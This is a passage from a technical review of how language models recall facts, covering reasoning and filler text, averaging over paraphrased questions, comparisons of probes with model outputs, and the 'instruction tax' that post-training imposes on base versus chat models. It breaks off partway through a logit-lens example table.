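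The authors favour recall over deduction because the questions are simple and the gains from thinking are concentrated on encoded facts. But the difference between encoded and unencoded facts is limited evidence for this. For about four-fifths of the encoded facts that GPT-5 doesn't recall directly, it fails in only one direction, so thinking has to fix only that direction. If a model fails both encoding tasks for a fact, even with the article's text, it is likely to fail more of the open questions about that fact too, and thinking would have to fix all of them. The comparison also includes only about 100 unencoded facts for GPT-5. Comparing facts on which a model fails the same number of questions would be a fairer test.

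Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5's pass rate rose from 74% to 93% on reverse questions and from 83% to 95% on direct ones, which reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. The improvement on reverse questions doesn't require a reverse link either, because a model that reasons in writing can list several bands and check the bassist of each, which turns a reverse question into a set of direct ones.

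### Filler text and related facts

Thinking could help because it gives the model more computation or because of what the model writes. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Thinking to Recall*. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a test of difficult facts, and another 1,000 about the four relations used in *Inside-Out*.

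Reasoning increased the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, although few questions had those labels. This makes it less likely that the gains came mainly from breaking down complicated questions.

To test the effect of computation alone, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match its length. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

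With its ordinary reasoning, the model had an expected accuracy of 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. Filler therefore produced most of the improvement in single answers. Over many samples, it fell short of real reasoning, which suggests that the content of the reasoning also matters.

The second experiment tested whether related facts help. The researchers extracted the facts from each reasoning text, removed statements that linked the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the gain over many samples and worked much better than a text of the same length without facts.

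For instance, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning first. It answered correctly when given the list of kings from its earlier reasoning, with the statement that identified the tenth left out. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

A list of the other kings is also a clue, because it rules out wrong answers. The researchers also kept some statements that mentioned the correct answer without connecting it to the question. When they removed every mention, the list helped less, but still clearly more than the filler did. The clues came from the model itself, unlike the article text in WikiProfile, so any improvement must draw on information the model already had.

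Incorrect facts had the opposite effect. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions could cause both wrong facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared reasoning texts for the same question.

### Recall, recognition and the missing activations

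These results support a broad form of prompt-dependent recall, in which the same model can fail to answer a plain question but succeed after more computation or with related facts in its context. Training can have a similar effect. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers made it recall those facts reliably without reasoning. This works only if the model sometimes samples the right answer.

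Models often fail to produce answers they can recognise. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 first characters for each answer and choose among the results by its own scores. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one result was correct, but accuracy improved little because the model usually gave its original wrong start the highest score. A model can thus score the right answer above a comparable wrong one but below its own mistake.

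Questioning can't determine what happens inside the model when it fails. The right answer may never enter the activations, which is the strict form of prompt-dependent recall, or it may appear in the middle layers and be outweighed by another answer later on. The model outputs the same wrong text in both cases. Filler could help in either case, by giving the model more chances to retrieve the fact or by changing which answer outweighs the other.

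Calderon and colleagues didn't train probes on the WikiProfile facts, so it's unknown whether a probe would find the answers that their models failed to recall. The Gemma 3 models have public weights, so researchers could test this by training a probe to read the answer from the activations at the end of the plain question. If the probe succeeded on encoded facts that the model fails to recall, and couldn't get the answers from the question's text alone, then the model would be bringing those facts into its activations but failing to use them.

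## Scoring many paraphrases of the same question

If a model misses an answer only because of the question's wording, combining its output scores across many paraphrases should recover the answer and close the gap between probe and output. Any gap that remains needs another explanation.

The paraphrases must have exactly the same meaning, with no added clues. Telling the model that the Volvo B58 is a bus may help it name the manufacturer, but success then wouldn't prove that the original phrasing was the only problem.

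### Four ways to combine wordings

Suppose a researcher has *k* wordings of one question, q₁ to q_k, and a list of candidate answers. There are four common ways to combine the results:

- Average log-probability gives each candidate *a* the score (1/k) × [log P(a|q₁) + … + log P(a|q_k)], and the highest score wins. It estimates which answer the model favours across wordings in general. One wording that gives a candidate almost no probability can sink it.
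- Majority vote takes the answer that the model gives most often. It needs no access to probabilities, but it ignores how close each decision was.
- Best wording counts a question as correct if the model answers at least one wording correctly. It estimates the most that rewording could bring out, and it includes lucky guesses.
- The share of wordings answered correctly estimates how likely the model is to be right on a randomly chosen wording. It measures reliability and can't recover a missing answer.

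Averaging helps because it cancels noise. If each wording adds noise with variance σ² to a score, and the noise in any two wordings has correlation ρ, the variance left after averaging is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging scores over five wordings leaves a fifth of the noise variance if the noise is uncorrelated across wordings. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Gemma 3 27B rated the quality of 2,780 journal articles using 58 similar prompts, and averaging over prompts improved the ratings.

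A probe's scores also contain noise, so researchers have to average them over the same wordings as the model's outputs. Comparing averaged outputs with probe scores from a single wording would make the gap between the probe and the outputs look too small.

### Three facts and five wordings

In this invented example, each question has one right and one wrong candidate answer. Each number is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so the model is correct when the number is positive.

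| Fact | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 5 of 5 |
| B | −0.5 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2 of 5 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1.8 | 0 of 5 |

Suppose a probe ranks the right answer first for all three facts, both on wording 1 and on average. On wording 1, the model's output gets only A right, so the gap between probe and output is two facts. Averaging the output scores across wordings corrects B, because the right answer leads by a large margin on some wordings and trails by only a small margin on the others. Fact C stays wrong under every wording, so it needs another explanation, such as a late layer that overrides the right answer.

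B counts as correct under average log-probability and best wording, but not under a majority vote. Its knowledge score K from *Inside-Out* is only 0.4, because K averages over wordings after ranking the candidates. To test whether the wording caused the error, researchers need to combine the scores before ranking the candidates.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, split the variance in correctness into two parts. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let θ be the share of a fact's wordings that the model answers correctly. Then

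variance of R = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The first term is the variation between wordings of one fact, and the second is the variation between facts. In the example, θ is 1, 0.4 and 0 for the three facts. The total variance is 0.249, with 0.080 from wording and 0.169 from facts, so wording accounts for 32%.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model's correctness depends on wording. A model can reach 80% accuracy by answering every wording of 80% of the problems correctly and no wording of the rest, in which case wording explains none of the variance. It can also reach 80% by answering 80% of the wordings of every problem correctly, in which case wording explains all of it.

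Researchers collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems and tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. Their results imply that wording accounted for 37% to 45% of the variance in whether the model answered correctly, depending on the dataset. The model was also more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four datasets, so tests that rely on machine-written paraphrases may understate the effect of wording.

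This split doesn't measure hidden knowledge, though. Fact C adds nothing to the wording term, and neither would a fact the model had never learned.

### Why the best wording rewards luck

A model that guesses between two answers has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.5⁵). With four options, the chance is 76%. Even in free-form answers, a 2% chance per try becomes almost 10% over five tries. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent lucky correct answers, because a small change of wording can change the model's guess.

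Three controls can correct for the extra chances to guess right that a model gets from many paraphrases. Researchers can give an equal number of tries to the probe, or to a single wording sampled repeatedly. They can also find facts that the model gets right under some wordings and test those facts on held-back wordings. If the successes were lucky guesses between two answers, the model will be right only about half the time on the new wordings. Finally, they can score a plausible wrong answer as if it were right and count how often it wins under at least one wording. The true answer's wins are evidence of knowledge only if they are more frequent than the wrong answer's.

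In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) show how much it matters to treat all answer options equally. They reworded the options of multiple-choice questions, not the questions, and scored each option by its most probable wording. When they reworded only the correct option, accuracy on science questions rose by about 8 points in a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14 points in models with 3 and 8 billion. They take this as evidence that many errors come from unfamiliar phrasing.

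But when every option was scored using its best wording, the smallest English model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%, and the two larger ones gained only 1.4 and 2.3 points. Most of the original improvement therefore probably came from trying more wordings for the correct answer than for the other options.

The same study also found that phrasing affects scores. The team trained one model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back, so the training texts contained the same facts in different words. Under standard scoring, the first model was 2.3 points ahead on easy science questions. Scoring each option by its best wording reduced the gap to 0.1. Models trained on the same facts can therefore give an answer different probabilities because of how the benchmark phrases it.

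### From ParaRel to current models

The idea of asking a question in several ways is older than chat models. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. A model might fail to complete "Obama is a _ by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a _". By finding better prompts automatically and combining their answers, they raised accuracy on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, from 31.1% to 39.6%. Some of this gain may come from the better prompts rather than from combining them.

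In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. According to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), ParaRel adds equivalent fill-in-the-blank prompts to LAMA and limits the model to a fixed set of candidate answers. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to each version. The early language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT were generally inconsistent. Further training with a consistency objective made the models more consistent and better at producing the correct facts.

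In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of about 1,250 sampled pairs had the same meaning.

On the SimpleQA benchmark, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of questions right with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across wordings. For 13.9% of questions, its result on the original wording differed from its most common result across wordings, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

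However, the mismatch rate overstates how often correctness changes, because it also counts changes between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but got only about 1% of the questions right, so nearly all its changes must have been of this kind.

How much rewording helps depends heavily on how the answers are combined. Majority voting changed SimpleQA accuracy by between −3.4 and +0.1 points, so it brought out almost no extra knowledge. Counting a question as correct if any wording gets the right answer gave much higher accuracy across the benchmarks, in some cases 30 points above the original wording, but lucky guesses raise this score. The majority vote was also unusually strict because it counted all wrong answers together. If a model gives the right answer twice and three different wrong answers once each, an ordinary vote picks the right answer,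 but this one records a failure.

Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own paraphrases before answering. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right, but some did so mainly by attempting more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on attempted questions fell.

### When the scoring method causes the variation

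In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the content of the task. When they scored the options by log-likelihood, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

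Many studies of the probe-generation gap compare probes with output probabilities, so a probe may look better than the output just because one template happened to suit the scoring method badly. Scoring errors can be large in either direction. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma 4 got 86.6% on a cybersecurity test when the researchers ranked options by log-probability and 45.7% when it wrote its answers, while Qwen3.6 got 59.2% by log-probability and 85.9% in writing.

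Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation. In the study by Hua and colleagues, human annotators found that correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions overall, ranging from 52% on a set of graduate-level science questions to 88% on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered only 15.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly in tests by Faghih and colleagues. If its accuracy was similar in Hua and colleagues' study, it may have been inconsistent on a large share of the questions it could answer at all.

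### The WikiProfile test

Calderon and colleagues compared source-like and conversational wordings of questions on WikiProfile. They ran 104 tests, one for each combination of 13 models, thinking on or off, and four pairs of question types. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. However, a model can have the same pass rate on both wordings while getting different facts right on each.

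To see how many facts could flip unnoticed, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two wordings:

| | Passes wording 2 | Fails wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes wording 1** | 700 | 100 |
| **Fails wording 1** | 100 | 100 |

The model passes 800 questions under each wording, so the pass rates are equal. But 200 questions pass under one wording and fail under the other, so the model can answer 900 under at least one wording. The equal pass rates are still evidence against a large general advantage for source-like wording.

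Some facts would flip even if the wording stayed the same, because the answers were random samples. A better test would compare the number of facts that flip between wordings with the number that flip between two batches of answers to the same wording.

### Are probes stable across wordings?

A probe can also be right about a fact under one wording and wrong under another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested linear and non-linear probes and P(True) on the same set of statements, altered by adding typos, changing the word order, negating or translating. They also trained new probes on the altered statements, so a mismatch between training and test data can't explain a decline in performance.

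In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods began with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements. All three got worse as the text became less probable under the model, and P(True) declined fastest. The gap between probe and output may therefore grow on unusual text. But the pattern may reverse in larger models, because the non-linear probe declined much more steeply in the 70B version, while P(True) became slightly more robust with size.

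Ordinary paraphrases can cause a much larger drop if the probe's training data contains only one wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on wrong answers. A direction learned from the original TruthfulQA questions had a nearly perfect AUC on that wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on rewordings, even those that only replaced some words.

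*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more stable signal. In Qwen2-7B, differences between correct and incorrect answers produced about 17 times as much variance as rewordings did. But the rewordings only added phrases such as "Simply put" before the answer. The researchers also measured variance in a subspace chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers, which tends to raise the ratio.

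Larger models may represent truth more consistently across negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though the paper counted any AUC above 0.5 (chance) as success.

Probe scores also depend on the text around a statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that scores responded to earlier sentences that supported or contradicted the statement, as they should, but often also to irrelevant ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) applied a fixed probe throughout conversations and found that, in Qwen2.5-7B, its score moved with the answer the model kept after the user's next message. Averaging scores over contexts could therefore mix the probe's response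 to the fact with its response to the rest of the prompt.

### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have combined the probe scores across a question's paraphrases, done the same with the output scores for those paraphrases, and then measured the gap between the two again. Haller and colleagues come close, but they scored each alteration separately.

In his counting study, Venkatesh used the logit lens instead of a trained probe to read Llama-3.2-3B's internal states, and recorded its outputs, for five wordings of one prompt. The correct count was 10. Under two of the wordings, the top-ranked number before a late layer was 10, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. Under a third, the top-ranked number was 8, yet the model answered correctly. The wording can change the answer even when this internal reading stays the same, so an unstable output need not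 mean an unstable internal signal.

A direct test could use the questions from *Inside-Out*, with perhaps ten wordings of each and a fixed list of candidate answers. Researchers would train the probe on several wordings of other facts, average each candidate's probe scores and output scores separately across wordings, and compare the resulting rankings with those from a single wording. If the output then ranked answers as accurately as the probe, wording would be a good explanation for the gap. If both improved equally, averaging would mainly have removed noise. The facts on which only the averaged probe ranked the right answer first would be the best ones to use in tests of what happens inside the model.

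## Comparing base models with their chat versions

Gekhman and colleagues tested only chat models, so they couldn't tell whether post-training created the gap. Comparing a chat model with the base model it came from could test this, but researchers usually prompt the two differently. They give the base model a text to complete, such as "The area of Lake Victoria is", and ask the chat model a question inside a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. If the base model does better, the cause may be its weights or its prompt.

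### Weights, prompts and readings

A full design gives both models both kinds of prompt. It then measures each of the four combinations twice, once from the model's output (O) and once with a probe (P):

| Weights | Prompt | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Completion | O₁ | P₁ |
| Base | Chat | O₂ | P₂ |
| Chat | Completion | O₃ | P₃ |
| Chat | Chat | O₄ | P₄ |

The differences between these scores isolate separate effects:

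- O₁ − O₃ is the effect of post-training on the answers when the prompt stays the same.
- O₃ − O₄ is the effect of the prompt on the chat model's answers.
- P₁ − P₃ is the effect of post-training on what a probe can find.
- (P₃ − O₃) − (P₁ − O₁) is the amount by which post-training widens the gap between probe and output.

The usual comparison, of a base model's completion with a chat model's reply, mixes the first two effects:

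O₁ − O₄ = (O₁ − O₃) + (O₃ − O₄)

A chat model could recall as many facts as its base model and still score lower, for example because it puts its answers in sentences that a strict grader rejects.

The base model's scores with a chat prompt are the hardest to interpret, because a base model may carry on the conversation instead of answering. They are still useful for checking whether the prompt affects both models equally.

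Each row also needs its own probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on bare statements often pointed in a different direction from probes trained on prompts that asked whether a statement was correct, and didn't transfer reliably to those prompts. So a probe trained on a base model's completions could do badly on a chat prompt even if the chat model's activations contained the answer.

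### The instruction tax

Khalil and Mourad measured three of the eight scores, all from outputs. They were choosing a model for a competition to extract facts from language models without fine-tuning or looking anything up. They asked each model for the areas of 100 places, using several wordings and 8 to 12 samples. The most frequent answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. The table gives each model's accuracy with its best wording, followed by the share of places for which at least one sample gave the right answer.

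| Model | Base, completion | Chat, completion | Chat, chat prompt | In any sample, base | In any sample, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

In the usual comparison, Gemma-3-27B's base version is 0.29 ahead of its chat version. Giving the chat version the completion prompt doesn't help, so the difference must come from the weights. In Gemma-3-12B, the chat version's weights lower the score by 0.40, and the chat prompt raises it by 0.05. In Mistral-Nemo, the weights account for 0.05 of the 0.08 difference and the prompt for the other 0.03.

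With only 100 places, the two small differences may be noise. If the accuracies of 0.72 and 0.64 were independent, their difference of 0.08 would be little more than one standard error (about 0.07), although testing both models on the same places makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The difference of 0.30 for Gemma-3-27B is about five standard errors.

Across the whole competition, which covered six kinds of fact, Gemma-3-27B's base version scored 0.684 with completion prompts, and the best system that Khalil and Mourad built around the chat version scored 0.568, a difference of 0.116. When they ran the same system on both versions, the chat version scored 0.085 lower, so about a quarter of the original difference came from the prompts and the rest of the system. The loss from using the chat weights was also 0.085 in Gemma-3-12B, but it was 0.016 in Mistral-Nemo and zero in Gemma-2-27B.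 Khalil and Mourad call this loss the instruction tax and conclude that its size depends on how the developer tuned the model.

Other model families show a similar spread. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts answers that changed from right to wrong after instruction tuning, and those that changed from wrong to right. On knowledge questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 23.4 percentage points and gained 5.1, while the 3-billion-parameter model lost 6.8 and gained 13.3.

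### Has the chat model forgotten the facts?

Khalil and Mourad infer from the Gemma-3-27B results that the chat model forgot facts it had learned. But their "knowledge probe" is a set of prompts, not a classifier on activations, so it can only measure what the model outputs. A chat model that still stored facts about an area but rarely output them would get the same score as one that had lost them.

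The fall in the share of right answers that appear in at least one sample is weak evidence of forgetting, because post-training can make a right answer rarer just by making the model favor its top answers more strongly. Suppose a base model gives two wrong answers probabilities of 50% and 30% and the right one 20%. If post-training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the right answer falls to 5%. Its chance of appearing at least once in 12 samples drops from 93% to 46%, even though the model has forgotten nothing and still ranks the answers in the same order.

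Some evidence supports Gekhman and colleagues' suspicion that post-training concentrates probability in this way. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B each answer 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times, then grouped answers with similar spelling. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the chat model's fell into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the chat model.

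Much of this effect depends on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, the chat model's share of single-group questions was 32% when answers were limited to 40 tokens, but 8% when the limit was 200. The base model's share stayed near zero at every length. Some of the difference between the models could come from prompt format if the base model also received a different kind of prompt.

The loss of variety also differs between training recipes. In a chat model built on Mistral-7B, the share of single-group questions rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The share reached 4.0% after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. In a Llama model tuned with the Tulu 3 recipe, the share ended at only 0.5%.

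Some of the correct answers that never came up in *Inside-Out* might therefore appear if researchers sampled from the base versions instead. But if post-training only made a model's answers less varied, its most frequent answer would stay the same. That answer was right for 88% of places in base Gemma-3-27B and 58% in the chat version, so on many questions post-training must have made a wrong answer more likely than the right one.

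A model's test score can fall after fine-tuning even if the model hasn't forgotten the answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They then examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. On 77.3% of them, the fine-tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong format for the strict grading. A prompt with four solved examples recovered 90% of the 300 answers, so the model had kept most of those facts.

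This was narrow medical training, and chat training may not produce the same kind of error. Khalil and Mourad extracted a number from each answer and allowed a 5% margin, so wordiness is less likely to explain their results. Post-training can also damage the model's knowledge itself. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the false answers that follow training on unfamiliar facts to the loss of familiar ones.

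Training a probe on each version's activations would distinguish between the two explanations. In the invented example below, the model's answers and the probe's predictions are drawn from the same candidate areas, and the numbers are percentages correct.

| | Base model | Chat model that lost the facts | Chat model that suppresses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Probe | 92 | 62 | 92 |
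| Gap | 2 | 2 | 32 |

The two chat models have the same output scores and differ only in their probe scores. A drop in the probe's score would be less conclusive than an unchanged score, because post-training might have put the information into a form that a linear probe can't read.

### What post-training leaves in place

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internals of base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, first testing whether the two versions store facts in the same places. They gave a model four solved examples and then a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", to classify as TRUE or FALSE. They replaced one activation at a time with the activation from a matching true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and recorded how far the output moved towards TRUE. They averaged the results over many pairs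 of statements to map which layers and tokens affected the output.

The maps for base and chat Llama were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. But Du and colleagues rescaled each map to its own range and set the lower half of that range to zero, so a chat model in which every replacement had half as much effect could produce the same map. The result suggests that post-training didn't change where the facts are stored, but it can't show that replacements had as much effect in the chat model as in the base model.

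The directions that separate true from false statements were also similar. The researchers trained probes on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. On the chat version of Llama, probes trained on the base model's activations came within 4 percentage points of probes trained on the chat model's own. Probes trained and tested on the chat model averaged 92.7% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for the base model. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests differed greatly between the two versions, which shows that the method can detect changes where they exist.

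Du and colleagues then copied activations between the models. Activations from the base model almost always moved the chat model's verdict as the chat model's own activations would. Activations from the chat model often failed to do the same in the base model. They conclude that the chat model can still use the base model's representations of facts, but has also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

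Copying activations from the base model into the chat model, the direction that worked, is the more informative test of the post-training explanation. Its success makes it unlikely that post-training broke the later layers' ability to use a fact, at least for simple verdicts. It doesn't show that the chat model can still retrieve the fact by itself, because the copied activation supplies the information. The researchers also didn't select facts that only the base model could recall.

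The same method could locate the instruction tax. Suppose base Gemma-3-27B recalls a lake's area and the chat version doesn't, and someone copies the base model's activations at the lake's name into the chat model. If the chat model then gives the right area, its later layers are working and the fault lies in how it looks up the fact. If it doesn't, the later layers may be blocking the answer. (Copying activations between two prompts in one model, which a later section covers, can't make this comparison.)

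### Probes usually improve

On collections of true and false statements, probes do better on chat models than on base models. If post-training generally erased information about what is true, they should do worse. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, using the same statements and template. With 100,000 labelled examples, the probe's error on the chat version was between 0.60 and 0.87 times its error on the base version at every size. Post-training also reduced the error in OLMo-3, another model family, and supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to produce the gain.

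The gap also widened only if the models' own answers improved less than the probes did. Chat training includes practice in judging users' statements, which might improve the model's answers as much as the probe's. The results are also averages, so information about truth in general could improve while thousands of rare facts, such as the areas of lakes, became harder to retrieve.

Two other studies tested probes that predict a model's own mistakes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a probe predicted success on a set of competition mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.77 for base Qwen2.5-7B and 0.84 for the chat version. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that probes detected errors about equally well in the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 at four of five sizes, and better in the chat version at the smallest. Such probes are harder to compare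 across versions because each version makes different mistakes, so the probe's task changes too.

### Judging and listing under one prompt

The base-model control in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of weights and format more carefully than most comparisons, though it doesn't use a probe. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-7B a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model judged each word separately in one task and listed all the words that fit in the other. Models did better at judging, and the control tested whether chat training caused this by rewarding short answers.

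Both versions received the same plain-text prompt with three solved examples, and the chat version was also tested with its own template. The scores are F1, which combines the share of listed words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model lists.

| Version and prompt | Listing | Judging | Difference | Words listed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 0.384 | 0.521 | 0.14 | 8.5 |
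| Chat, plain text | 0.382 | 0.499 | 0.12 | 6.8 |
| Chat, chat template | 0.417 | 0.516 | 0.10 | 5.5 |

The base version of Qwen2.5-7B already showed the difference between judging and listing, so chat training didn't create it. The base model didn't stop too early either, since it listed an average of 8.5 words when only 4.9 were right.

This supports the easier-recognition explanation and suggests that the weakness can come from pre-training. But the task gave the model all 15 words, so it required no recall of facts. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the instruction tax, which was large for areas and almost absent (0.012) for the countries that border a given country.

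### Common mistakes in base models

If imitation of human text causes the gap, base models should already show it, and chat training, which usually rewards true answers, should narrow it on popular misconceptions. An instruction tax would have the opposite effect. Even if both effects were large, they could cancel out in the overall score of a benchmark that mixes popular misconceptions with obscure numbers.

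The medical fine-tuning experiment hints that chat training hides the tendency to repeat misconceptions without removing it. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the share of probability that models assigned to the true answers in TruthfulQA's answer lists. After medical training, this share fell only slightly in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, from 44.2% to 42.7%. It fell from 64.8% to 49.0% in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, and from 58.7% to 45.9% in the 3-billion-parameter chat version. Both Qwen models kept their scores on general exam questions.

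One explanation is that medical training undid part of what the Qwen models had learned in chat training, whereas the Llama base model had no chat training to undo. The Qwen base models' scores would help test this. Scores also around 45% would suggest that the Qwen models had returned to their pre-training behavior, while much higher scores would mean that medical training had done some new damage.

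None of this measures a gap between probe and output. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes were more accurate than the models' answers in several models, including GPT-J, which is a base model, so a gap can exist without chat training. But the gap wasn't confined to popular misconceptions, which suggests that imitation is at most part of the cause.

A probe's training also affects what it can find on such questions. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, probes that detected ordinary prediction errors were at or near chance on confident false answers to TruthfulQA, with an AUC of 0.499 for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.568 for Mistral-7B. Training text may lead a model to predict a popular falsehood, in which case the falsehood isn't a prediction error that these probes could detect. Probes trained on labels of true and false, like those of Gorbett and colleagues,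 can do better. A fair test of imitation would be to train that kind of probe on the base and chat versions and check whether its lead over the model's own answers differs between popular mistakes and other questions.

### No study fills the whole design

No published study appears to report all eight scores for the same facts. Khalil and Mourad compared outputs only. Villuri and colleagues tested base models as well as chat models, but with different kinds of prompt. Park and colleagues measured both probes and answers, but in chat models. *LUMOS* did the same with OLMo 2. It reports 84% for a probe on rare facts and 54% for the models' behaviour, but subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap, because the 84% is the probe's average score, not its accuracy.

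The closest study is *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), which covers 16 models, including base and chat versions. It compares several probes with the answers models give when prompted to classify a statement. The statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some are about invented things and so are neither true nor false. In some settings, common probes did worse than asking the model.

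Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore have both a probe result and a model's answer for the same statement, which most base-and-chat comparisons lack. But their models judge statements that already contain the fact, and the instruction tax appeared when models had to recall the fact themselves. It is still unknown whether post-training widens the gap between probe and answer on recalled facts.

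## Following the correct answer's rank through the layers

Comparing a base model with its chat version can show that post-training made the answers worse, but not where in the network a correct answer gets lost. To find out, researchers can compute what the model would answer if it stopped after each layer, and plot the correct answer's rank at each one. If the correct answer moves up the ranking and then drops, this suggests that a late layer overrode it, but the pattern can have several other causes.

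### How the logit lens works

A model gets its logits by normalising the final residual-stream vector (rescaling it to a standard size) and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the vector h_ℓ at the last position after any layer ℓ:

z_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Sorting the logits in z_ℓ gives the rank of the correct answer's token at layer ℓ, either in the whole vocabulary or among a few options such as A to D.

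At the last layer, the lens should reproduce the model's real output exactly, which is a simple check on the code. Rana (2026) had to rerun every experiment in *Semantic Gravity Wells* after finding several errors in the first version, including code that normalised the last vector twice.

The invented example below shows three patterns in a 32-layer model that answers all three questions incorrectly. Each number is the correct answer's rank in the vocabulary.

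| Pattern | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
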